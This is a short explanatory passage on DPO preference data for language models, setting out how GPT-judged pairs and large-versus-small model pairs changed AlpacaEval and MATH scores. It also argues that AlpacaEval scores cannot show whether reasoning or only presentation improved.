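Replacing the old pairs with new GPT-judged ones raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points and lowered scores on the other tests by nearly two. The nine-test average hardly changed, so it hid both effects. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new pairs failed because both answers were usually good, which left little meaningful contrast to learn from. They improved the data by including answers from weaker models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

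The large-over-small pairs needed no judge because the team assumed that an answer from Qwen3 32B was better than one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. Training on these pairs gave almost the same AlpacaEval score as the first GPT-judged set, but a much higher MATH score (79.1 compared with 72.2). The large model's answers were useful mainly when paired with worse ones. Training the Think version to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but using the same kind of answers as the preferred half of each pair made it better.

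Both readings are therefore right about some training data. DPO teaches presentation when two good answers differ mainly in presentation, but it can also teach reasoning when one answer is better reasoned than the other. Models trained on each kind of data scored 46 to 50 on AlpacaEval, so a score in that range doesn't show whether a model's reasoning improved or only its presentation.
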